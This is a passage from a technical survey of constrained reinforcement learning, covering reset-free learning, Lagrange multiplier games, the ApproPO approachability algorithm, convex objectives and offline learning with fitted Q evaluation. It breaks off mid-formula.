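The proof in the previous section assumes that every episode starts from the same distribution. When a robot learns in the real world, someone usually has to carry it back to the starting point after each attempt. Nguyen and Cheng consider a robot that instead starts each episode wherever the last one ended. A person steps in only when the robot cannot continue, for example because it has fallen over or, in a stacking task, has knocked a block off the table. Each intervention is a reset, and the aim is to earn a high reward with few resets.

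Earlier methods for this problem train a second policy that brings the robot back to a good starting state, or arrange several tasks so that finishing one prepares the next. According to Nguyen and Cheng, these methods had been tested in experiments but had no provable guarantees.

### A sequence of constrained problems

Some states are reset states, but the agent does not know in advance which ones. If it enters one, it receives no more reward in that episode, and the next episode starts from a state drawn from an unknown distribution. Otherwise, the next episode starts from the state where the current one ended. The start states s_1, …, s_K therefore depend on the agent's past behaviour. A state can also include a description of the current task, so the same model covers a robot whose tasks change over time.

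Being in a reset state costs 1, and every other state costs 0. After a reset the agent waits in a dummy state without reward or cost until the episode ends, so an episode costs at most 1. Writing the start state as a second argument, V_c(π;s) is the probability that policy π needs a reset when it starts from s. Episode k then poses the problem

maximise V_r(π;s_k) subject to V_c(π;s_k) ≤ 0.

The rewards, costs and transition probabilities are the same in every episode, and only the start state changes. The total violation, Σ_k V_c(π_k;s_k), is the expected number of resets given the start states and policies. The actual number can differ by chance, but typically only by order √K.

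Nguyen and Cheng assume that for any sequence of start states, some Markov policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current step and state) avoids resets in every episode. Assuming this for the first start state alone would not be enough. Suppose a wrong action in the first episode leads to a reset, and the person then puts the robot in a state where every action leads to another reset. The agent cannot tell which actions are wrong before trying them, so there is a fixed chance that it will need a reset in every later episode.

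The assumption allows the agent to reach a state partway through an episode where no action is safe. But each episode starts in the state where the previous one ended, so a robot that is toppling over when an episode ends must count as already needing a reset.

### Why different start states usually need different policies

The two-state example at the beginning showed that the best policy can depend on the starting distribution. It can also depend on which fixed state the agent starts in. Suppose start state A always leads to a state M, while start state B leads to M half the time and otherwise to a state where nothing happens. In M, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. Let x be the probability of choosing the risky action in M, and let the limit on expected cost be 1/4.

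The expected cost is x from A and x/2 from B, so the best choice is x = 1/4 from A and x = 1/2 from B. Choosing x = 1/2 would break the limit from A, and choosing x = 1/4 earns only half the possible reward from B. A Markov policy must use the same x in M wherever the episode started, so no Markov policy is optimal from both. A policy that remembers the start state can use a different x for each, and Nguyen and Cheng note that a shared saddle point always exists if such policies are allowed.

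This is a problem for the game because the policy player's regret measures its performance against a single fixed policy. If the optimal policy changed from episode to episode, low regret against a fixed policy would not imply that the agent was close to the optimum. In the example, however, the problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because x = 0 is then the best choice from both start states.

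### One policy that is optimal from every start

The proof that this works in general begins by ignoring the reward. Let Q*_c(s,a) be the lowest probability of a reset that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s, and let V*_c(s) be the lowest it can achieve from s with any action. (Both also depend on the step, which the notation leaves out.) The restricted action set of state s contains the actions that achieve this minimum:

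Ā(s) = {a : Q*_c(s,a) = V*_c(s)}.

In a state where the agent can still be sure of avoiding a reset, these are the actions that keep it sure.

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, relates a policy's reset probability to its individual actions:

V_c(π;s) − V*_c(s) = expected value under π of Σ_h [Q*_c(s_h,a_h) − V*_c(s_h)],

where s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h. No term in the sum can be negative. Now take a start state from which resets are avoidable, so that V*_c(s) = 0. If π never causes a reset from there, the left-hand side is zero, and so every term on the right must be zero with probability 1. This means that π only takes actions from the restricted sets. Conversely, a policy that only takes such actions never causes a reset. The limit on the whole episode has become a rule about which single actions are allowed.

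If we delete all the other actions, we get an unconstrained reinforcement learning problem, so dynamic programming finds a single deterministic policy, π*, that is optimal from every start state.

The argument needs both a zero limit and a non-negative cost. With a limit of 1/4, some terms in the sum can be positive, and the agent has to decide where to incur cost. In the two-state example the limit was zero, but the agent could use a negative cost in one state to offset a positive cost in the other.

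It remains to find the multipliers. For each start state s, let λ̂(s) be a value of y ≥ 0 that minimises

max_π [V_r(π;s) − yV_c(π;s)].

By strong duality, the minimum is the highest reward attainable from s without a reset, which is V_r(π*;s). Every policy π therefore satisfies

V_r(π;s) − λ̂(s)V_c(π;s) ≤ V_r(π*;s),

and the policy player cannot gain by deviating from π*. The multiplier player cannot gain either, because V_c(π*;s) = 0 and so the payoff under π* is the same for every multiplier. The pair (π*, λ̂) is thus a saddle point for all the start states together.

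### What replaces the Slater gap

No policy satisfies these constraints strictly, because a reset probability cannot be below zero. The Slater gap ξ is therefore zero, and the bound H/ξ on the multiplier is of no use. The last inequality shows how large the multiplier has to be instead. For every policy that risks a reset,

λ̂(s) ≥ [V_r(π;s) − V_r(π*;s)] / V_c(π;s).

With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and it is enough to check this for them. A finite multiplier therefore exists, and the smallest one is at most H/p, where p is the smallest non-zero reset probability of any deterministic policy from s.

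For example, suppose a walking robot can use a fast gait or a slow one in episodes of ten steps. The fast gait earns 9 on average but causes a fall in 10% of episodes, while the slow gait earns 7 on average and never causes a fall. The multiplier must be at least (9 − 7)/0.1 = 20. If the fast gait caused a fall in one episode in a thousand, with the same average rewards, the multiplier would have to be at least 2,000. A small chance of an accident therefore requires a large multiplier here, as a small Slater gap does in other problems.

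Nguyen and Cheng also allow continuous state spaces, where a finite multiplier may not exist. Suppose an episode begins with a random move to one of infinitely many states. In each of them, a risky action adds 1 to the reward but causes a reset with probability 1/2 in the first state, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. For any finite multiplier λ, the risky action is still worth taking wherever its reset probability is below 1/λ. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition in this case, such as the bound on the multiplier that their algorithm assumes.

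### The reduction theorem

In the game for this problem, the multiplier player chooses a function of the start state. In each episode k it picks a function λ_k, and the policy player, who may see this function, picks a policy π_k. The payoff is

L_k(π_k,λ_k) = V_r(π_k;s_k) − λ_k(s_k)V_c(π_k;s_k),

so only the function's value at the current start state matters. Let R_p be the policy player's regret against π*, and R_d(λ) the multiplier player's regret against a fixed function λ. Nguyen and Cheng prove that

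reward regret ≤ R_p + R_d(0) and
expected resets ≤ R_p + R_d(λ̂+1).

The proof applies the previous section's argument to each start state and adds up the results. The start states can arise in any way, and may even depend on the agent's earlier actions, because the saddle-point inequalities hold at each state separately. An earlier paper, *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (Cheng, Combes and colleagues, 2020), has the same aim and uses a saddle point to turn reinforcement learning without constraints into an online learning problem.

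Since the expected cost of an episode is never negative and the limit is zero, a safe episode cannot offset a reset in another. The signed and strong violations are equal here, so the theorem bounds both.

The reward regret can still be negative, since the fast gait earns 2 more on average than the slow one despite the falls. This contradicts Nguyen and Cheng's argument that the agent, which earns nothing after a reset, cannot gain an advantage over π* by resetting. But the saddle-point inequality limits such gains in each episode to λ̂(s_k) times the reset probability. If λ̂ is at most B everywhere, the strong regret is at most the reward regret plus B times the expected number of resets, so it is sublinear too.

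A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares the agent with π* from the start states the agent reached, which may be worse than those π* would have reached. A robot that ends an episode in a corner with little reward nearby has no regret in the next episode if it does the best it can from there. Nguyen and Cheng reply that a person would reset a robot stuck in a bad state. This does not cover a robot that is free to move but has little to gain within the next H steps.

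### An algorithm for linear MDPs

To show that both players can achieve low regret, Nguyen and Cheng construct an algorithm for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a known function φ maps each state-action pair to d numbers, called features. The transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in these features, with coefficients that the agent doesn't know. Any finite MDP fits this form if each state-action pair has its own feature. For the costs to be linear, a linear function of the features has to equal exactly 1 in reset states and 0 elsewhere. This is somewhat stricter than the paper's description of the condition, which is only that the features can separate reset states from the others.

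The multiplier is also linear, with λ(s) = θ·ξ(s), where ξ(s) is a known feature vector with norm at most 1 and θ is a vector of weights to be learned. The algorithm assumes that λ̂+1 has this form for some weights θ* with norm at most B, and that the designer knows B.

At the start of an episode the agent observes s_k. At every step it then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(α[Q_r(s,a) − λ_k(s_k)Q_c(s,a)]),

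where Q_r and Q_c are its current estimates of future reward and of the probability of a reset. This is a softmax policy. The number α is proportional to K, so in a long run the agent nearly always takes the action that looks best.

After the episode, the multiplier player takes a step of online gradient descent. It multiplies ξ(s_k) by the estimated reset probability and a step size of B/√k, then adds the result to the weights θ. The agent then updates its estimates from all the data so far, raising the reward estimates and lowering the cost estimates where it has little data. This optimism makes the agent explore, but it also makes the agent treat unfamiliar actions as safer than its data suggest, so it has to learn about some dangers by needing a reset.

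The analysis adds up three losses. Using a softmax instead of always taking the best-looking action costs at most 2H(1 + B + H) in total, however many episodes there are. The multiplier player's gradient descent adds at most 1.5B√K. The third and largest loss comes from errors in the estimated values. In each player's regret these errors are multiplied by the changing multipliers λ_k, but those terms cancel when we add the two regrets. With high probability, the reward regret and the expected number of resets are both at most

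Õ((B+1)√(d³H⁴K)),

where d is the number of features, H the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes and B the bound on the multiplier's weights. The symbol Õ means that constants and logarithmic factors are left out. For a finite MDP with |S| states and |A| actions, d is |S||A|. In d, H and K the bound grows as fast as that of the algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff on which it builds, so handling changing start states does not worsen the rate.

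The bound in the paper's introduction leaves out the factor B + 1, which is large when rare accidents require a high multiplier. In the gait example λ̂ + 1 is 21, so B must be at least 21. With d = 10 and H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 70,000√K. There can be at most one reset per episode, so the bound is informative only once K exceeds 4.8 billion. An actual robot might need far fewer resets than this worst-case bound, but Nguyen and Cheng ran no experiments to test this. They suggest trying other learners for either player, such as optimistic mirror descent for the multipliers, and leave nonlinear models to future work.

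### Knowing the size of the multiplier

Linearity is the milder of the two assumptions about the multiplier. Any function above λ̂ is also part of a saddle point, because a higher penalty lowers the payoff of policies that risk a reset but doesn't affect π*. (In the previous section's worked example, by contrast, a multiplier above λ* made the agent too cautious.) The features have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most B, so λ̂+1 is at most B. A constant multiplier of B would therefore work for every start state, and a single constant feature can represent it.

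Knowing B is a much stronger assumption. It even makes the multiplier player unnecessary for the guarantee. Suppose the agent simply uses a penalty of B for every reset from the beginning. Then

R_d(0) = −B Σ_k V_c(π_k;s_k) ≤ 0,

and R_d(λ̂+1) is not positive either, because B is at least λ̂ + 1. The theorem now bounds both the reward regret and the expected resets by R_p alone. The policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − Bc, and the paper's own lemmas bound its regret by the same Õ((B+1)√(d³H⁴K)).

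A fixed penalty is enough because every best response to a multiplier above λ̂ avoids resets completely. This does not hold for constrained problems in general, as the two-state example showed. Learning the multiplier could still help in practice if B is a large overestimate, since the multiplier starts at zero and rises only when the agent estimates a risk of resets. The proved bound contains B either way, so it does not reflect this advantage.

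If the designer does not know B, they can let the penalty grow as K^{1/4}, like the cap in the previous section. The reward bound is again of order K^{3/4}, while the bound on resets grows only as √K once the penalty is well above λ̂. In the gait example, the run needs at least 194,481 episodes for the penalty to reach 21.

### Multipliers from neural networks

Safe-control researchers have also used multipliers that vary with the state, usually because they want the agent to be safe from every state and not just on average. This creates infinitely many constraints when the state space is continuous, so *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a neural network that takes a state and outputs a multiplier.

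Such a network might also show which states are dangerous. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which applies the idea to autonomous driving, gives the optimal multiplier as zero in safe states, finite on the boundary of the safe region and infinite where no policy can satisfy the constraint. The infinite case matches the reset-free game, where the multiplier player could keep lowering the payoff by raising the multiplier if a reset were unavoidable from the start state. But when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero, only the smallest optimal multiplier measures how tempting a risk is. The network may have learned a larger multiplier that is also optimal, so a high output need not mean that a state is dangerous.

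*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that can take the same form as in the reset-free problem. In one version, the discounted number of unsafe steps must be zero from every start state. The paper argues that a single multiplier makes the agent too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. Under this version of the constraint, neither problem would occur if the agent played an exact best response to a high enough constant multiplier, so the argument concerns policies that training has only partly optimised.

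Varying the multiplier causes its own problems. Zhang and colleagues report that training a multiplier network by gradient ascent leads to severe oscillations. The multipliers lag behind changes in the policy, and an error at one state spreads to similar states because the network generalises. When the policy starts visiting different states, further training can also erase the penalties the network had learned for dangerous states that the policy no longer visits.

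Their method adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which responds immediately when the policy becomes unsafe. It also computes a target for the multiplier at each state,

max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0},

where F(s) measures the violation from s and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty, and trains the network to match these targets. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and in their experiments the method achieved higher reward and better safety than earlier ones. These results concern convergence and final performance, and do not limit the number of accidents during training as a regret bound would.

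## Requirements given as a convex set: the ApproPO algorithm

Every constraint so far has been a limit on an expected total. A designer may instead want a robot to spread its visits evenly over an area, or to visit places about as often as a human expert does. Both goals require a list of visit frequencies to be close to a target list. Miryoosefi and colleagues handle such requirements with ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization), which uses the same kind of game between policies and multipliers.

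At every step the agent observes d numbers, called measurements, which might record the distance it moved, whether it hit a rock and which cell of a grid it is in. The vector z(π) contains their expected discounted totals under policy π. The designer specifies a convex set C of acceptable vectors, and the task is to find a mixed policy π with z(π) in C. There is no reward to maximise, although the designer can include reward among the measurements and require a minimum.

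A limit on one cost is the special case in which C is a half-space. A ball, such as the set of all visit frequencies within a certain distance of the uniform distribution, is equivalent to infinitely many such limits, one for each tangent hyperplane. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives another example, in which a convex constraint can make the policy robust when the designer knows only that the true cost function lies in a convex set.

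### Blackwell approachability

The algorithm's name refers to a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about games whose payoffs are vectors. In such games the minimax theorem can fail, so it can matter who moves first. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which the player picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y, and the payoff is the pair (x,y). The player wants x to equal y. A player who sees y first can match it, but no fixed x works against every y.

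If the game repeats, the player can copy the opponent's previous move. After K rounds the sum of the x's and the sum of the y's differ by at most 1, so the average payoff is within 1/K of a pair of equal numbers. Blackwell's theorem generalises this to any closed convex set C. A player can bring the average payoff as close as desired to C, whatever the opponent does, if and only if every move of the opponent has a reply whose payoff lies in C.

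Abernethy and colleagues prove that approachability and no-regret learning are equivalent, meaning that any algorithm for one can be turned into an algorithm for the other. To approach a set C, a no-regret learner picks a direction leading away from C in each round, and the player replies with a move whose payoff has no positive component in that direction, whatever the opponent does. If the average payoff stayed at a fixed distance from C, the payoffs would have a positive component on average in some fixed direction. The learner would then have linear regret for not choosing that direction throughout, which is impossible for a no-regret learner.

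For the converse, let the payoff vector have one entry for each option the learner has, equal to the learner's loss minus that option's loss. The learner has sublinear regret exactly when the average of these vectors approaches the set of vectors with no positive entries. Blackwell noticed that his theorem yields no-regret algorithms in this special case.

*Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines whether the equivalence also preserves the rate of convergence. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) shows that approachability is also equivalent to driving the average gradient of a learner's losses to zero.

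### Distance as a maximum over directions

In constrained reinforcement learning the environment does not play against the agent. ApproPO therefore needs only a learner that picks directions and a reinforcement learning algorithm that replies to them. Suppose first that C is a convex cone, which means that sums and non-negative multiples of vectors in C are also in C. Its polar cone C° contains every vector λ with λ·y ≤ 0 for all y in C. These are the directions that lead away from C. For any vector x,

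distance from x to C = max of λ·x over all λ in C° with length at most 1.

To see why, let p be the point of C closest to x. The vector x − p lies in C° and is perpendicular to p. For any λ in C° with length at most 1, λ·p ≤ 0, and so

λ·x ≤ λ·(x − p) ≤ |x − p|.

The direction from p to x, scaled to length 1, gives equality.

Finding the mixed policy closest to C is now a zero-sum game with payoff L(π,λ) = −λ·z(π). The policy player maximises the payoff, and the multiplier player minimises it by choosing λ from Λ, the set of vectors in C° with length at most 1.

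This removes the need for a multiplier cap. Take a cost limit b and a reward floor v, and let the two entries of z be V_c − b and v − V_r. The target cone contains the vectors with no positive entries, and the multiplier player picks two non-negative weights, λ_c and λ_r, whose squares add up to at most 1. The payoff is

L = λ_r(V_r(π) − v) − λ_c(V_c(π) − b).

Dividing by λ_r gives the ordinary Lagrangian, up to a constant, with multiplier λ_c/λ_r. This ratio can be as large as needed while the weights stay inside the unit ball.

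### The algorithm

Each round k of ApproPO has five steps.

1. The multiplier player announces its current direction λ_k.
2. The algorithm combines the measurements at each step of an episode into a single reward, −λ_k·z.
3. An off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm, the oracle, finds a policy π_k whose expected return is within ε₀ of the best possible.
4. The algorithm runs π_k for several episodes and averages the measurements, which gives an estimate ẑ_k within distance ε₁ of z(π_k).
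5. The multiplier player moves to λ_k + ηẑ_k, where η is the step size, and then returns to the nearest point of Λ. It does this by subtracting the nearest point of C and, if the result is longer than 1, shortening it to length 1.

After K rounds, the output is a mixed policy that draws one of π_1, …, π_K uniformly.

In the one-state example used for the general theorem, with its cost limit of 0.5 and a reward floor of 0.5, the risky action gives the vector (0.5, −0.5) and the safe action gives (−0.5, 0.5). Suppose the multiplier player starts at (0, 0), where all policies tie, and the oracle chooses risky. The gradient step leads to (0.5η, −0.5η), and the nearest point of Λ is (0.5η, 0). Only the overrun is now penalized, so the oracle chooses safe, which moves the multiplier player to (0, 0.5η). The oracle then chooses risky again, so the two actions alternate from the first round on. The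 ordinary multiplier took 20 risky rounds to reach λ* = 1. ApproPO avoids this delay, but it was given the optimal reward in advance.

### What the error bound contains

Let B be the greatest possible length of the measurement vector at a single step. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the mixed policy's distance from C exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

(B/(1−γ) + ε₁)K^(−1/2) + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

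This follows from the earlier result on average play. Without errors, the mixed policy falls short of the best one by at most the multiplier player's average regret, and the first term is the bound on that regret for online gradient descent. The other two terms do not depend on K, so if the oracle always returns a policy worse than the best one, or the estimates are always inaccurate, more rounds will not remove the error.

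The first term assumes that the multiplier player starts at zero, which is within distance 1 of every point of Λ. The published algorithm lets the player start anywhere in Λ. Two points of Λ can be 2 apart, and in that case the proof gives a first term 2.5 times as large.

With B = 1, γ = 0.9 and exact oracles, the bound is 10/√K. Reaching a distance of 0.1 therefore takes 10,000 calls to the oracle, each of which may involve training a policy. If ε₀ = 0.05 and ε₁ = 0.01, the permanent errors account for 0.07 of the 0.1, and the number of calls rises to about 111,000. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) studies the related problem in which players have only approximation algorithms for choosing their moves.

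If some policy meets the requirement, it has λ·z ≤ 0 for every λ in Λ, so its return is non-negative in every round. The oracle can therefore stop as soon as it finds any policy with a return of at least −ε₀, and the bound still holds. If the estimated return is below −(ε₀ + ε₁), no mixed policy reaches C, and the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible. That conclusion can be wrong if the oracle, a reinforcement learning algorithm, fails to find a good policy that exists.

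ApproPO also keeps a cache of earlier policies and their measurements. A policy's return is linear in its measurements, so checking whether a cached policy is good enough for a new direction takes one dot product and no training.

### General convex sets and rewards

ApproPO can turn a convex set C that is not a cone, such as a ball, into a cone by adding a coordinate. It gives every point of C an extra entry κ > 0 and then takes all non-negative multiples of the resulting vectors. For example, a disc at height κ becomes a cone with its tip at the origin. Every policy's measurement vector gets the same extra entry κ, and at that height the cone coincides with C. The nearest point of the cone may be at a different height, so the distance to the cone can be smaller than the distance to C. But if κ = R/√(2δ), where R is the length of the longest vector in C, the distance to C is at most 1 +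 δ times the distance to the cone.

A large κ brings this factor close to 1 but lengthens the vectors, which increases the multiplier player's regret. Suppose B = 1, γ = 0.9, R = 10 and δ = 0.5, which makes κ = 10. The lengthened vectors then have length at most √(10² + 10²), about 14.1, and reaching a distance of 0.1 takes 45,000 calls to an exact oracle, compared with 10,000 for a cone. Miryoosefi and colleagues state a looser bound, with κ divided by 1 − γ, which would require 2.7 million calls.

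The extra coordinate can be avoided, because the distance from a point x to any closed convex set C is the maximum, over all λ with length at most 1, of λ·x minus the largest value of λ·y for y in C. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) builds on an approachability algorithm that uses a formula of this kind. It also restores the opponent from Blackwell's setting, who now influences both the measurements and the next state, and proves that an agent can approach the target set without knowing the transition probabilities.

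Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest maximising a reward by binary search over the reward floor v. If ApproPO reports that a floor is infeasible, the search tries a lower one, and otherwise a higher one. With total rewards between 0 and 10, ten tests narrow the floor down to within 0.01. Any rejected floor is above the optimum V_r(π*), so the highest accepted floor is at most 0.01 below it. If the corresponding mixed policy is within 0.1 of the target cone, it earns at least V_r(π*) − 0.11 and exceeds the cost limit by at most 0.1. Neither bound depends on the Slater gap or on λ*, which earlier determined how high the cap had to be. However, the search has to run ApproPO about ten times, though the runs can share one cache.

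### The Mars rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid world called Mars rover. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner without hitting a rock. It loses a little reward at every step, and with probability 0.05 a random action replaces the one it chose. The discounted probability of hitting a rock must not exceed 0.2.

The experiment compared ApproPO with RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization), which adjusts Lagrange multipliers while it trains a policy to maximise reward. ApproPO used the same actor-critic learner as RCPO for its oracle and had to achieve a reward of at least −0.17. Over 25 runs, both methods satisfied the safety limit and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 environment steps, fewer than the number of oracle calls in the worst-case calculation above.

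In a second version, ApproPO also had to keep its visit frequencies within 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the upper-right half of the grid, excluding rocks. It learned to move around more widely, with similar safety and reward, and used a similar number of samples. RCPO cannot enforce a requirement like this. The comparison on reward is less informative, because the floor of −0.17 was chosen to be just below RCPO's final reward. ApproPO therefore did not have to find out how much reward was attainable, and the experiment did not test the binary search.

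### Mixtures of few policies

The storage problem with mixed policies is serious for ApproPO, whose output may contain thousands of neural networks. Far fewer are enough, because any average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) uses a similar fact to prove that with N constraints, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most N + 1 stationary policies.

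*A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) finds such a short list during training. Its method minimises half the squared distance between the mixture's measurements and C. The gradient points from the nearest point of C to the current measurements, and the oracle finds a policy whose measurements lie furthest in the opposite direction. The method adds this policy to its list and computes the weights that would bring the weighted average of the measurements closest to the nearest point of C, allowing negative weights at this step. If all the weights are positive, it adopts them. Otherwise it moves from the old weights towards the new ones until a policy's weight reaches zero, drops that policy and computes the weights again.

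The list contains at most d + 1 policies. Cai and colleagues also prove that if the oracle returns only deterministic policies, no method can always work with fewer. Their approach needs no step size or extra coordinate.

The guaranteed distance falls as 1/√K over K rounds, the same rate as ApproPO's. If the problem is feasible, half the squared distance after K rounds is at most 16Q²/(K+2), where Q is the greatest length of any policy's measurement vector. With Q = 10, as in the earlier calculation, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 320,000 calls, 32 times ApproPO's figure for a cone.

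The basic version of Cai and colleagues' method, without the reweighting, is also a game, although they present the method as an alternative to the game. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) points out that this kind of gradient method results when the policy player best-responds and the multiplier player always picks whatever would have been best so far.

In one navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal in at most 11 steps on average, with at most 0.5 of them in a risky area. One route takes 12 steps and avoids the area, and another takes 10 steps and enters it once, so choosing between them with equal probability meets both limits exactly. With a deep actor-critic oracle, the new method kept about two policies over 50 runs and reached a smaller error than ApproPO. ApproPO stored at least ten times as many policies without its cache, and still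 considerably more with it. With a tabular oracle, the new method made hardly any progress for about 100 rounds before it found a policy that helped.

A short list of policies saves memory, but the agent still takes the risky route in half of all episodes. If there are few enough states, averaging the occupancy measures, as in the first section, gives a single policy that meets the limits without randomly choosing a policy at the start of each episode. For large state spaces, the occupancy measures are hard to compute, and the mixture may be the only practical option.

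### Concave objectives

Some goals call for maximising a concave function of visit frequencies. Entropy is an example, since it is highest when visits are spread evenly. Zahavy and colleagues treat the equivalent problem of minimising a convex function f of the occupancy measure q. Such a function is the maximum of the linear functions that lie below it:

f(q) = max over λ of [λ·q − f*(λ)].

Here f*(λ), the Fenchel conjugate, is the smallest amount we must subtract from the function λ·q so that it never exceeds f. The multiplier player picks λ, and the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. ApproPO is the case where f measures the distance to C. The value of f at the average occupancy measure exceeds its minimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets.

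The reward has to keep changing during the game because some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward, while maximising entropy can require a randomised policy. In the entropy game, a multiplier player that follows the gradient of f sets the reward for taking action a in state s to −log q̄(s,a) − 1, where q̄ is the average occupancy measure so far. The reward is therefore higher for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely visited.

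Zahavy and colleagues show that the policy player can also make one update per round, using an algorithm with low regret under changing rewards, instead of solving a whole reinforcement learning problem each time. This reduces the number of samples needed for error ε from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², provided the multiplier player knows the true occupancy measures. An agent that has to estimate them may lose this advantage, though Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old samples would preserve it. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) uses the same convex-loss framework to look for periodic policies.

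*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) studies how to maximise a concave function of expected reward subject to a convex constraint on expected costs, while the agent is still learning the environment. Its algorithm, ConRL, solves a constrained planning problem before each episode. If neither function changes by more than L per unit of change in its inputs, the reward regret is at most L times the bound for linear problems, and the constraint violation is at most L times the number of costs times that bound. Regret and violation are both calculated by applying the relevant function to play averaged over episodes, so an agent can score well on visiting places evenly by concentrating on a different place in each episode.

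On a Mars rover task and a box-pushing task, ConRL needed far fewer episodes than ApproPO or RCPO, neither of which explores deliberately. Both tasks had linear limits, so the experiments did not test the concave and convex functions.

With large or continuous state spaces, the occupancy measure has too many entries to handle directly. In *Double Duality*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace it with the expected values of a fixed set of features. They use Fenchel conjugates for the curved functions and a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, and prove that the regret and constraint violation of the resulting mixed policy grow as √K up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm assumes an oracle for a planning problem that is NP-hard in general.

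The method optimises the objective in a single run, without a search over reward floors, so the multiplier needs a cap again. Li and colleagues set the cap equal to the Slater bound on the optimal multiplier, but a cap at that value can be too low, as the one-state example showed.

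## Learning from a fixed dataset under constraints

ApproPO runs every new policy for several episodes to measure its costs. This can be too dangerous or expensive for tasks such as driving a car or controlling a power grid, even when there are plenty of records of people doing them. Le and colleagues study what an agent can learn from such records alone, which is called batch or offline reinforcement learning. The agent receives n transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the resulting reward and costs, and the next state, and cannot collect more. The policies that produced the data may have performed badly and broken the limits.

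### From fair classifiers to policies

Le and colleagues took their version of the game from Agarwal and colleagues' work on fair classification. Suppose a lender trains a classifier to decide who gets a loan, and demographic parity requires equal approval rates in two groups of equal size, A and B. If group A's rate is too high and the multiplier on that constraint is 0.2, approving a training applicant from A adds 0.2 to the loss and approving one from B subtracts 0.2, while a wrong decision still adds 1. Because the fairness penalty now applies to each decision separately, any algorithm for cost-sensitive classification, which allows different penalties for different errors, can compute the best response. The algorithm does not have to be designed for the fairness requirement, and the finished classifier does not need an applicant's group as an input.

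The same method works for equalized odds, which compares approval rates separately among people who repay and people who default. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows a perfect classifier even if the groups repay at different rates. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reduction to more than two classes and to several fairness requirements at once, with the same kind of convergence guarantee.

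The lender can check a classifier's approval rates by running it on the training data. A new policy is harder to check because it may visit different states from those in the records, so its cost does not appear in the dataset. Estimating that cost from the existing records is called off-policy evaluation.

### Fitted Q iteration and fitted Q evaluation

In round k the policy player faces an ordinary offline learning problem with reward r − λ_k·c, where λ_k and c have one entry per constraint. Le and colleagues solve it by fitted Q iteration, an older method that consists of a series of regressions. It starts with an arbitrary function Q_0(s,a). In iteration j it computes a target for every recorded transition,

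y = r − λ_k·c + γ max_{a′} Q_{j−1}(s′,a′),

and fits a function Q_j, such as a neural network, that predicts y from s and a. After J iterations, the policy π_k takes the action with the highest Q_J in each state.

The multiplier player needs to know the costs of π_k. For this, Le and colleagues introduce fitted Q evaluation, which runs the same regressions with the target

y = c + γQ_{j−1}(s′,π_k(s′)).

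The maximum disappears because the aim is now to predict the cost of a given policy, π_k. The algorithm uses the estimated future cost of the action π_k would take in s′, even if the person who produced the data acted differently there. If the data contain few examples of that action, the estimate may be poor.

A common alternative, importance sampling, reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the policy that collected the data. When the new policy is deterministic, a trajectory's weight drops to zero at the first recorded action that differs from the new policy's choice. Le and colleagues' car-racing data contain trajectories of up to 469 steps. Even if the policies agreed 99% of the time at each step, fewer than 1% of trajectories that long would agree throughout. On this task, importance sampling typically gave an estimate of zero,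 and fitted Q evaluation was far more accurate than the alternatives. On a small grid, fitted Q evaluation performed about as well as the best alternative.

### Updating the multipliers and deciding when to stop

The multiplier player uses exponentiated gradient, the exponential-weights method introduced earlier, with a fixed total Λ divided among the m constraints and one dummy entry. After each round, it multiplies every entry by exp(η × estimated overrun) and rescales them to sum to Λ. (Le and colleagues print a minus sign in the exponent, which would lower the multiplier on a violated constraint. Agarwal and colleagues have the correct sign.) With one constraint, Λ = 30 and η = 50, the multiplier starts at 15, and an estimated overrun of 0.02 raises it to about 21.9.

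The algorithm calculates the gap between the players from their average play, as in the general theory, and stops when the gap is at most ω. Here, both payoffs in the gap are estimates. Each round requires two runs of fitted Q iteration, one for the current multipliers and one for their average, and 2(m + 1) runs of fitted Q evaluation. If fitted Q iteration fails to find the best response to the average multipliers, the gap looks smaller than it is and the algorithm may stop too early.

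Le and colleagues prove that after K rounds the estimated gap is at most

2Λ log(m+1)/(ηK) + 2ηΛG²,

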